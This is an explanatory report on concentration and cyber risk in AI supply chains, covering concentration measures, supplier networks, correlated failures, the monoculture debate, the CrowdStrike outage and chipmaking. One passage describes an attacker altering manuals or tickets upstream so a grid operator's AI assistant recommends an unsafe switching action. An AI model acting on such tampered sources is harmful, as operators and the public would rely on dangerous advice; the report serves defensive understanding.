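# Securing AI supply chains: dependence on a few suppliers and the cyber risks it creates

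## What an AI system is built from and how few firms supply it

An AI supply chain is the set of organisations, hardware, software, data and models needed to build and run an AI system. Hardly anyone owns the whole chain. A hospital that offers its patients a chatbot will usually have bought it from a software company, which pays a model developer for the answers. The developer rents computers from a cloud provider, which buys chips made in a factory on another continent. Each buyer gets something it could not produce well, or at all, but comes to depend on its supplier. If a supplier breaks down, stops selling or passes on something that an attacker has tampered with, its customers are affected too, and at several stages of the chain they have almost nobody else to buy from.

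Researchers define the AI supply chain in different ways. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain of organisations, in which an upstream organisation provides inputs that materially enable a downstream organisation's AI work. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, lists components instead: data sources and labelling, trained models, software libraries, hardware, cloud services, and the channels through which updates arrive. Engineers need the list of components to work out what might break, but working out who could raise the price or stop delivering requires knowing the organisations.

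### One request, followed upstream

An employee might use the messaging program Slack to ask a question of Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic. Slack is the application, the program the employee deals with directly. Such an application often adds instructions and some of the company's own documents to the question, and it passes all the text on.

The text goes to a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text and other data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text and receive an answer while the model stays on the provider's machines. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An API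 customer can lose access overnight, a risk that someone running a downloaded model avoids, though they have to maintain the model and trust the file. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released through an API, more than in any other way. Many companies adapt another developer's large general-purpose model, called the base model, to their own task.

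Model weights also depend on suppliers, because someone has to collect and label the training data. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has prepared such data for Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to supply relationships compiled by Cen and colleagues. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, which had also supplied three of its competitors.

A program that turns weights into an answer has to load them, divide the arithmetic among many chips and keep many users' requests in order. Engineers assemble this software from existing pieces, many of them free, rather than writing it all from scratch. A piece that another piece needs in order to work is called a dependency. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a large developer may rely on code by people it has never heard of.

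The program runs in a data centre, a building full of computers with the power, cooling and network connections they need. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out this capacity for training models and for answering requests afterwards, which engineers call inference. Accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI, do most of the computing. The best known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia, the leading designer, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI. It leaves the manufacturing to other companies, chiefly the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories make almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. TSMC needs machines that print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of those.

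"Chain" is a slightly misleading word for all this, because a firm can depend on a competitor through an intermediary and money can travel in a circle. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, competes with OpenAI but has used its models through a licence from Microsoft. In one circular case that Cen and colleagues trace, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group; G42 was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX; MGX invested in OpenAI; and OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Such a loop has no clear upstream end, and trouble at any of the four firms could affect the other three.

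### What there is to protect

Security engineers look for three properties in a system. Confidentiality means that only the intended people can read something, such as a model's weights, a customer's questions or the design of an unreleased chip. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means that it works when someone needs it.

Losses of integrity are often the hardest to notice because nothing has to crash or be stolen. Thapa and colleagues give the example of a company that runs an electricity grid and uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort out incidents. The assistant searches manuals, past incident tickets and the vendor's notices. An attacker can alter one of these sources upstream without touching the grid. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure, and an operator who is short of time accepts it. Availability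 can be lost even without an attacker, through a flood, a faulty update or a supplier's lawful decision to leave a country.

Protecting one property of an AI system can weaken another. For example, keeping the only copies of a model's weights on the developer's own machines helps keep them secret, but leaves customers with nothing to run when those machines stop.

Three further terms describe how a loss spreads. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops everything that depends on it. A chokepoint is a stage with so few actors that they can halt or steer the flow to everyone downstream. The term implies that somebody is in control, whereas a single point of failure may be old software that nobody maintains. A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw. Thapa and colleagues point out that an upstream compromise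 can create this kind of risk across otherwise independent organisations. For example, two hospitals in different countries that have never dealt with each other could lose the same function at the same time.

### How to count suppliers

Whether a stage of the chain deserves to count as a chokepoint depends on its concentration, the degree to which a few suppliers provide most of an input. Economists usually measure this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. Write each supplier's share of the market as a fraction, square it, and add up the squares:

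HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. A monopoly scores 1, and n equal suppliers score 1/n. The score is the chance that two randomly chosen units of sales come from the same supplier.

If five firms sell a part, with market shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.415. The "effective number" of suppliers is the reciprocal, 1/0.415, or about 2.4. Although five firms sell the part, the market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms.

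The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are. It is the average gap between suppliers' shares across every possible pair, including each supplier paired with itself, divided by twice the average share. In the example, the average gap and the average share are both 0.2, so the coefficient is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. It is 0 when all suppliers are the same size and comes close to 1 when one firm among very many has the whole market.

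For someone who worries about a supplier failing, the effective number is a better guide than the Gini coefficient. Two firms that each hold half the market have a Gini coefficient of 0, which looks reassuring, but their effective number is only 2. Adding five firms with almost no sales to the example above raises the Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.75, but the HHI stays at 0.415 because the squares of their market shares are close to zero. However, the effective number doesn't show whether customers could switch suppliers. Even with an effective number of five, customers would have few alternatives if four of the five suppliers had sold all their output for the next two years.

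### A map of who supplies whom

Cen and colleagues have applied these measures to the whole AI industry. They started from 36 developers of large models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, a program searched Google for news of these developers' partnerships, investments and other deals, which produced over 13,000 documents. A language model went through each document twice and extracted every relationship it found in which one organisation supplied, funded, owned or worked with another. The researchers then merged variant names, dropped actors that appeared fewer than three times, and counted repeats of the same relationship within a month only once. The resulting network has 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. When the researchers checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, 45 agreed with the source on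 every point compared, one had the wrong status (proposed instead of established), and four had sources they could no longer check.

Among established ties between one company and another, the best-connected tenth of companies hold 80 per cent. The picture varies with the kind of tie:

| Kind of tie | Companies | Held by the top tenth | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company-to-company ties | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.835 | 51.0 |
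| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 0.780 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 79.2% | 0.831 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 | 27.6 |

Computing and hardware stand out for how heavily their ties cluster on a few companies. The documents mention 740 companies in this area, but 18.4 companies with equal shares of the ties would give the same concentration index. Ties are most evenly spread in data, at least by the Gini coefficient.

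Cen and colleagues also tracked the measures quarterly up to June 2026 and concluded that concentration is rising even as more organisations join the network. Their evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have risen, but they also report a rise in the effective number, which means that ties now spread over more companies. These changes can happen together because a growing number of small companies will raise the Gini coefficient even while the largest ones lose a little of their share.

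Google has the most ties in the network, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues separately measure how far upstream each firm is, using a method called SpringRank. It treats every supply link as a spring whose resting position puts the supplier one step above the customer, then finds the arrangement that puts the least total strain on the springs. Unlike a simple count of customers, this method can handle loops in the supply network. TSMC ranks highest, with a score of 1.60, because its customers also rank high: it sells to chip designers, who sell to cloud companies, who sell to model developers, who sell to everyone else. Other sellers of chips and computing capacity, such as Groq, Crusoe and Broadcom, rank just below it. Buyers rank lowest, among them the governments of the United States and India, the US military, Uber and Salesforce.

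ASML should rank above TSMC, but it is not in the top six. The ranking excludes actors with fewer than fifty recorded ties, and a search that starts from model developers probably finds few articles about the machines in chip factories.

The researchers also looked for firms that connect different parts of the industry. They used a standard algorithm to sort the network into clusters of organisations with many ties to each other. One cluster centres on OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, another on Anthropic, Amazon and several US government agencies, and another on DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They then counted each organisation's partners outside its own cluster. Google has 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459, Nvidia 443 and Anthropic 350, and Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to a failure at any of these. The inference is reasonable, but the clusters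 are not very distinct. About 55 per cent of all links run between clusters, so any organisation with many ties will look like a bridge between them. The result is more informative for computing and hardware alone, where Nvidia has 165 partners outside its cluster and the next firm, AMD, has 48. For models, OpenAI (213), Google (177) and Anthropic (168) have the most, and no firm is as far ahead.

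These figures count reported relationships, not market shares. A press release about a pilot project counts as one link, and so does a contract the customer could not stay in business without. Cen and colleagues expect that concentration would look higher if they could weight companies by revenue. TSMC's position suggests that they are right. It makes almost every leading AI chip but is not among the fifteen companies with the most supply ties, while Snowflake, which sells data-storage software, ranks seventh. The search started from 36 companies, which included Snowflake but not TSMC.

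That choice of starting points affects everything else. The program took at most sixty search results per developer per month, in English, from public pages, with San Francisco as the search location. The quota makes all 36 developers more prominent than companies that nobody searched for, and it probably flattens the differences among the 36, because a giant and a start-up have the same ceiling. Cen and colleagues treat the effective number of 27.6 for models, which is below 36, as a sign that their coverage is fairly good, but it could just as well be a product of the search. The map omits confidential contracts, which may include some of the most important ones. It is most useful for seeing who deals with whom and in which direction goods flow, and much less useful for judging how badly a supplier's failure would hurt anyone.

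### Who makes the models, and whose models people use

Models, at least, can be counted without relying on press coverage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, attributes 64.5 per cent of 2024's notable models to the United States and 24.2 per cent to China. The gap has since narrowed. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 95 notable models, including 50 from the United States (about 53 per cent), 30 from China (about 32 per cent) and 5 from South Korea. By November 2026, Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter containing these counts listed 59 models from the United States and 35 from China, which hardly changes the ratio between the two countries. The increase may be due to the research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps the underlying list and continues to add models after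 the year ends.

The models also come from few developers. Of the 95 notable models in the original count, OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, about half in total. Companies working without academic partners produced 87, and universities alone produced one. Epoch AI's staff judge which models are "notable" based on performance, citations and historical importance, so small differences between developers should not carry much weight.

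A count of releases gives a minor model the same weight as ChatGPT. Usage figures correct for that, but they vary by source. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent of the AI assistant market at the end of May 2026, Google's Gemini at 27.7 per cent and Claude at 10.3 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). These shares fit the monthly user numbers in the same article (1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million), which suggests that a person who uses two assistants is counted twice. The shares imply an effective number of a little over three suppliers. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) measures website visits instead of users. By that measure, ChatGPT's share fell from about 76 per cent in June 2025 to roughly 53 per cent in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9 per cent to 27 or 28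 per cent.

EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing firm Graphite that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. On that basis the effective number is about one and a half. Much of the disagreement between estimates probably comes from what each firm counts. Someone who asks ChatGPT twenty things a day and opens Gemini once a month adds one user to each, but hundreds of sessions to ChatGPT. User figures are the better guide to how many people would notice an outage, while sessions come closer to measuring how much activity would stop.

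It is harder to establish what share of AI use goes to each country's models. The three assistants with the most users in Sensor Tower's ranking all belong to American companies and together have about 84 per cent of the market. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which covers 37 countries, not including China, up to March 2026, found that the same three account for essentially all visits to chatbot websites, since people who use another chatbot nearly always use one of these as well. ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek together accounted for nearly 90 per cent of time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026*. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers send requests to whichever model they choose, Chinese models were handling more text than American ones by mid-2026.

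OpenRouter shows only a small part of the trade that matters most for a supply chain, the sale of models to other companies through APIs. The OECD analysts say they leave that trade out of their measure, and Sensor Tower and Similarweb likewise look at assistants and websites. When a chatbot's website goes down, its users have to wait or go elsewhere, but an API outage also stops the products of other companies, whose customers may never have known which model was behind them. No public figure shows what share of those products relies on each model developer.

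Bengio and colleagues list dependence on a few models among the obstacles to managing AI risk. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can appear in every application built on it, across several sectors at once. They add that developers and regulators do not know all the ways a model is used, so they cannot test for all of them before release, and that repairing a model afterwards disrupts the services already running on it.

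The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already described the market as highly concentrated and attributed this to the cost of entry. A developer has to spend heavily before it earns anything, and large developers can spread that cost over more customers and train later models on data from the users of earlier ones. The report also noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single points of failure in AI.

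Bengio and colleagues raise the possibility that separately developed models share vulnerabilities, because the models seem to process information in similar ways. Measures of market share would not capture this risk. An effective number of three suppliers is a safeguard only to the extent that the three fail at different times and for different reasons.

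## How one supplier's fault reaches everyone who depends on it

Suppose that 1,000 firms each rely on a supplier, and any supplier has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If every firm has its own supplier and the suppliers fail independently, an average of 10 firms a year lose their service. If all 1,000 firms share one supplier, the average is still 10, but it comes from a 1 per cent chance each year that all of them lose service at once.

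With separate suppliers, the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3 failures. Most years have between 4 and 16 failures, and fewer than one year in 500 has more than 20. With one shared supplier, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100 and everyone fails in the other year, so the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99.

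Most markets fall somewhere in between, and the HHI shows where. If suppliers fail independently and each serves a share of the 1,000 firms equal to its market share, then

standard deviation = 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99 × HHI)

The five-supplier market in the earlier example, with an HHI of 0.415, would have a standard deviation of about 64, only about a third less than a market with a single supplier.

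Swings in the number of victims matter because harm usually grows faster than that number. Ten hospitals that lose their laboratory systems can send samples to neighbouring hospitals while they wait for an engineer, but a thousand can't. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites industry data in which incidents that spread to several organisations cost disproportionately more than those confined to one. Yet each firm runs the same 1 per cent risk whether or not it shares a supplier with the others, so it has little reason of its own to avoid the one they all use.

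### Two suppliers that share a third

A hospital might buy chatbots from two companies so that it has a spare. If both companies rent computers from the same cloud provider, the spare is worth less than it seems. Let q be the probability that the cloud provider fails and takes both chatbots down, and p the probability that either chatbot fails for reasons of its own. The hospital loses both with probability

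q + (1 − q)p²

The first term covers a failure of the shared cloud, and the second covers the two chatbots failing separately while the cloud works. With p at 1 per cent and q at 0.5 per cent, the result is about 0.51 per cent. If the companies shared nothing, it would be 0.01 per cent, about a fiftieth as much.

The second chatbot still helps, because a hospital with only one would have a 1.5 per cent chance of losing it. A third chatbot on the same cloud would barely reduce the risk, which cannot fall below q, the probability that the cloud itself fails. To get below q, the hospital needs a supplier that uses a different cloud, which may cost much more than signing another contract.

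In 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the network addresses of websites, disrupted some 69 internet businesses, including Netflix, Spotify, Twitter and Airbnb, according to Geer and colleagues (2020). These businesses had little in common except their supplier. If each had run its own address service, an attack on one would have left the others running.

Buyers often have no way to estimate q. Cen and colleagues call all the organisations that a firm supplies, directly or through others, its "descendants", and a descendant several steps away may have no contract with the firm. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that when many companies build on the same few AI models, they share a dependency that none of them can see from its own position or fix with its own controls. Shelby is writing about British finance, where a survey by the Bank of England and the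 Financial Conduct Authority found that about three quarters of firms were already using AI by late 2024. Large general-purpose models accounted for about a sixth of the uses.

Even a weak correlation between failures makes their total number more variable. If the 1,000 firms have separate suppliers but their failures have a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of failures rises from about 3 to about 10. Failures can be correlated without a common supplier, since separately built models may make the same mistakes.

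### What an attacker stands to gain

Attackers choose where to strike, so the odds of failure depend on what a target is worth. An attack pays when

success probability × share of targets reached × total value > cost of the attack

Suppose the data of all the firms in an industry are worth $100 million to a thief. A small supplier serves 2 per cent of them, and an attack on it costs $200,000 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The thief can expect to take $600,000, for a profit of $400,000. The largest supplier serves 60 per cent but has a good security team, so an attack costs $1 million and succeeds 2 per cent of the time. The expected profit is only $200,000, so the small supplier is the better target. If the largest supplier's share grows to 80 per cent and its defences stay the same, the expected profit rises to $600,000 and it becomes the better target. A supplier therefore attracts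 more attacks as its share grows, unless its defences improve too.

Similar reasoning may explain why criminals long ignored Apple's computers. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when that would change. According to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, the model depended on two factors, market share and the effectiveness of defences. If antivirus software stops 80 per cent of attacks on Windows machines but Macs have no protection, malware gets into a fifth of the Windows machines it attacks and every Mac. Windows and Macs are then equally rewarding targets when the Mac's market share, m, equals 0.2 × (1 − m), so m is one sixth.

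Mass attacks on Macs came sooner than that. The Slashdot contributor Sparrowvsrevolution reported in *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware* (2012) that they began when Apple had only 11 per cent of the market, and that O'Donnell thought he had underestimated Windows antivirus software. By the same formula, a threshold of 11 per cent would mean the software was stopping about 88 per cent of attacks. That is plausible, but it was worked out after the event, and the formula leaves out the effort and expense of switching platforms. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, points out in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* that criminals who switch have to learn new skills and buy new tools. If O'Donnell is right, better defences on Windows, the dominant system, pushed attackers towards the Mac.

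Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, models how two platforms, their users and hackers respond to one another. The platforms decide how intensively to watch for intruders, users prefer the platform with more users as long as a breach doesn't spoil it, and hackers pick a target. A larger market share draws more hackers whatever the platform's defences. Because good security also attracts users, a platform that strengthens its defences can end up facing more attacks.

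The model also shows when extra users justify a stronger defence. Watching for intruders costs a platform c. When hackers attack, a platform that is watching gains v instead of losing v, a difference of 2v. Watching therefore pays when the fraction of hackers who target the platform exceeds c/2v. If c is $1 million and v is $50 million, the threshold is 1 per cent, so a supplier with a lot to lose will nearly always have reason to invest. Arce's results are theoretical and give the direction of each effect but not its size, so they don't show whether a big supplier's better defences outweigh the extra attacks.

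Geer and colleagues (2020) estimate when a small firm would be safer handing its security to a stronger defender that faces more attacks. A defender who stops 99.9 per cent of attacks has a less than 1 per cent chance of stopping about 4,600 in a row. In their example, the small firm stops only 75 per cent of attacks and faces one a year. Switching to the stronger defender makes it safer only if that defender faces 287 attacks or fewer in the year, because 0.999²⁸⁷ is about 0.75. If the small firm faces two attacks a year, the limit rises to 575.

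These limits are probably too pessimistic about large suppliers. The calculation treats each attack as independent, but a filter that blocks one phishing email will usually block later copies of it. It also assumes that anyone who breaks into the large supplier has broken into all its customers, which good internal barriers can prevent.

### When one holder is safer than ten

A secret, such as a model's weights or an unreleased chip design, can be safer with fewer holders. Suppose each firm that holds the secret has an independent 5 per cent chance of a breach. With ten holders, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder. For ten holders to be as safe as one, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.5 per cent.

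Extra copies have the opposite effect on availability. If each of ten firms has a 5 per cent chance of losing its copy, and the losses are independent, the chance that all ten lose theirs is about one in ten trillion. A developer has to decide which loss would be worse.

The 40 per cent figure applies to ten copies of the same secret. If ten hospital groups instead each store a tenth of a country's patient records, the average share leaked is 5 per cent, the same as if one group held them all. As with the 1,000 firms, splitting the records changes only how much the share leaked varies around that average.

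A single holder may not have the same 5 per cent risk as a smaller one. It is a more tempting target, but it may also have better defences. Geer and colleagues (2020) note that an antivirus company with more users sees new malicious programs sooner. But they also cite data on 300 enterprises, in which firms with more than 5,000 employees took longer to repair known flaws than firms with up to 500. For flaws that nobody was yet exploiting, the large firms took a median of 47 days longer to fix half and 157 days longer to fix three quarters. However, staff numbers are a poor measure of market share, and a company with many employees isn't necessarily a specialist in security.

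Competition can weaken security too. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) model companies that provide the infrastructure of financial markets. When several compete, they charge less and spend less on security, and they can be more vulnerable than a monopolist. Customers in the model still prefer several providers.

### The monoculture debate

Security researchers debated many of these points in the 2000s, mostly using Microsoft Windows as their example. They called a population of computers running the same software a monoculture, after fields planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

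*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued for diversity in operating systems. Windows then accounted for 94 per cent of consumer operating-system sales in the United States, and fast-spreading programs called worms had recently infected many Windows machines. The report distinguished diversity from redundancy. A spare computer protects against a random fault, but if it has the same flaw as the first, an attack that can reach both will disable both. The report called on governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than half the computers in any critical industry. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance, published the report but said its seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at the security firm @Stake after the report appeared, according to CIO Insight's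 *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra risk of a popular product its "monoculture penalty" and gave two reasons for it. Popular products attract more attackers, and infections spread faster among them because each attempt is more likely to find a vulnerable machine. The share of computers that are vulnerable can also determine whether an outbreak grows at all. Suppose an infected computer contacts an average of 1.5 others before someone cleans it. If 94 per cent of computers are vulnerable, it infects about 1.4 others and the outbreak grows, but if only 50 per cent are vulnerable, it infects 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. If each infected computer contacted thousands of others, the infection would spread in either case.

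The proposed limit helps less against faults that don't spread from machine to machine. If two systems each have half the market, the worst single failure is half as large, but the chance that at least one system fails is about twice as high. In the example of 1,000 firms, the standard deviation falls only from 99 to 70.

The US Air Force was meanwhile planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop on the risks in 2007, and Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported its findings. The workshop separated attacks by what they exploit:

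| What the attack exploits | Effect of identical software |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in setting up a machine | Helps, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully |
| Programming errors | Harms, because every machine has the same errors |
| Access that machines on a network grant one another | Often helps, because varied machines give an intruder more ways in |

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead and to add automated diversity, which makes random changes on each computer, such as where a program stores its data in memory, without altering what the program does. An attack that depends on the exact layout will then usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Microsoft had already announced such a feature for Windows Vista in 2006. Birman and Schneider (2009) took the argument to a wider audience in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, calling the conventional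 view of monocultures oversimplified and misleading.

The workshop participants based their advice on a belief that set-up mistakes were the most common way for attackers to get in, though they acknowledged that they had no data on this. They also acknowledged that automated diversity turns break-ins into crashes, which is a poor trade-off for a system that has to keep running.

By 2010 Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, was criticising the argument for diversity. Schneier on Security's *Software Monoculture* points out that crops owe their resilience to hundreds of varieties, and that two operating systems are little better than one. A company running both also needs expertise in both, and an intruder can enter through whichever is weaker. This argument is persuasive for break-ins but much less so for outages. If two systems are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently,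 both are down at once only 0.01 per cent of the time.

Identical software has another advantage. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that many copies of one program watch for attacks together, with any copy that detects one alerting the rest. Geer himself, writing later in ACM Queue, saw advantages both in having all computers alike and in having them all different.

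Later incidents have given both sides evidence. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack hit about 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries within a weekend through a single flaw in Windows. The damage would have been smaller if the devices had run a wider variety of operating systems. But the victims were running unpatched versions, and managing one standard system centrally is a good way to get patches installed. Geer and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that they chose their cases for the richness of the data rather than systematically. Nobody has shown that diversity reduces the total number of break-ins. There is much better evidence that it limits how far a single fault spreads, and the clearest example is a failure that no attacker caused.

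### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so that it can start early and track everything that happens. If a program crashes there, the whole computer crashes.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a file describing new attack techniques for Falcon to look for. It withdrew the file at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows machines with a recent version of Falcon crashed if they received the file in those 78 minutes. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected.

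CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value. A type of detection rule added in February had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Tests missed this because the rules they used accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. Several rules released in March and April worked for the same reason. One of the rules sent out on 19 July was the first to require a particular value in field 21. CrowdStrike's checking program approved it because it was built as if the code would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, Falcon tried to read the 21st value, which was beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

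Withdrawing the file didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to repair them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of Falcon installations on Windows to be back online. Spare computers were no help if they ran the same software and had received the same file, as the 2003 report had warned. Automated diversity would have helped little either, because it protects computers by turning attacks into crashes.

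In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the outage's effect on American hospitals that use Epic's patient-record software. They had already been scanning these hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they had figures from before the outage. On 19 July, 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with usable data, or 34 per cent, showed disruptions. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including access to scans and fetal monitoring. Another 631 were unrelated to care or could not be identified.

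In the two weeks before 19 July, an average of 6 connections to patient records failed per day, with a standard deviation of 3.7. On 19 July, 128 failed, which is 33 standard deviations above the average. Connections at different organisations normally fail separately, so a spike like this is what we would expect when a shared supplier fails. The scans can't prove that CrowdStrike caused each disruption, but the timing leaves little doubt that it was the main cause. The researchers did not measure harm to patients.

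CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file reached them by a separate route that bypassed both precautions. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files too, and lets customers decide when to accept them. If a first stage covers 1 per cent of customers and a fault shows up there, the other 99 per cent never receive it, even though the supplier's market share hasn't changed. CrowdStrike sends out such files quickly because attackers' methods change quickly, but with staged releases, customers in the last stage have to wait for protection.

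A staged release also depends on someone noticing the fault in the first stage. AI systems often fail less visibly than a computer that crashes. Shelby describes "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, perhaps because the supplier has changed the model behind an API. A bank's credit-scoring system could misjudge applicants for months while all its monitoring showed it working. To catch such a fault early, the supplier or its customers would have to check the answers as well as whether the service is running.

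## Chips, memory and the factories that make them

Trouble at a chip factory spreads more slowly than a faulty software file, which can reach customers on every continent in an hour, because the chips already in data centres keep working. But the trouble can take years to fix. An AI accelerator goes through at least six steps before anyone can use it, and most of those steps have very few suppliers.

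| Step | Leading suppliers | Position of the largest | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Huawei | Over 60% of AI computing capacity | Mostly the United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Sole maker of the most advanced kind | Netherlands |
| Wafers | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5% of contract chipmaking | Mostly Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50% of revenue | Mostly South Korea |
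| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | TSMC leads; estimates vary | Mostly Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Foxconn leads; estimates vary | Several countries, mostly Taiwanese firms |

### From a design to a working server

Chip design has the most competitors. AMD sells accelerators, and Google designs its own. But a customer who buys from both Nvidia and AMD still depends on TSMC, which makes chips for both. Software also ties customers to a designer. Engineers have spent years tuning AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Epoch AI judges Huawei's equivalent to be far less mature, so Huawei's chips achieve less of their theoretical speed. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

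Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength lets them print the finest features. A factory without them has to print each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. The United States and its allies keep these machines out of China, and Epoch AI thinks a Chinese version is unlikely before 2030. The best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's Rubin chips.

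At the wafer step, TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9 per cent and SMIC 5.4 per cent (Su, Newtalk, 2026). These shares give an effective number of about 1.9 suppliers. The number is lower for AI chips because the market figures include older and simpler chips that many factories can make.

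Much of TSMC's lead lies in how few flaws its factories leave on a wafer. If flaws fall at random, the chance that a die, a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer, has none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the die's area. Suppose a factory leaves 0.3 flaws per square centimetre. A die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's Ascend 910C chip, comes out perfect only 14 per cent of the time. At 400 square millimetres, the size in its successor, the Ascend 950, the figure is 30 per cent. A factory with 0.1 flaws per square centimetre would manage 51 and 67 per cent. Real yields are higher, since designers can switch off a flawed part of a die and sell the rest, but size and cleanliness matter in the same way. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for this reason when it came to rely more on SMIC.

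Engineers lower D by adjusting hundreds of production steps over months and years. Much of what they learn is never written down, so a company that buys the same machines doesn't get the same results. Even TSMC needs a long time to build outside Taiwan. It announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024.

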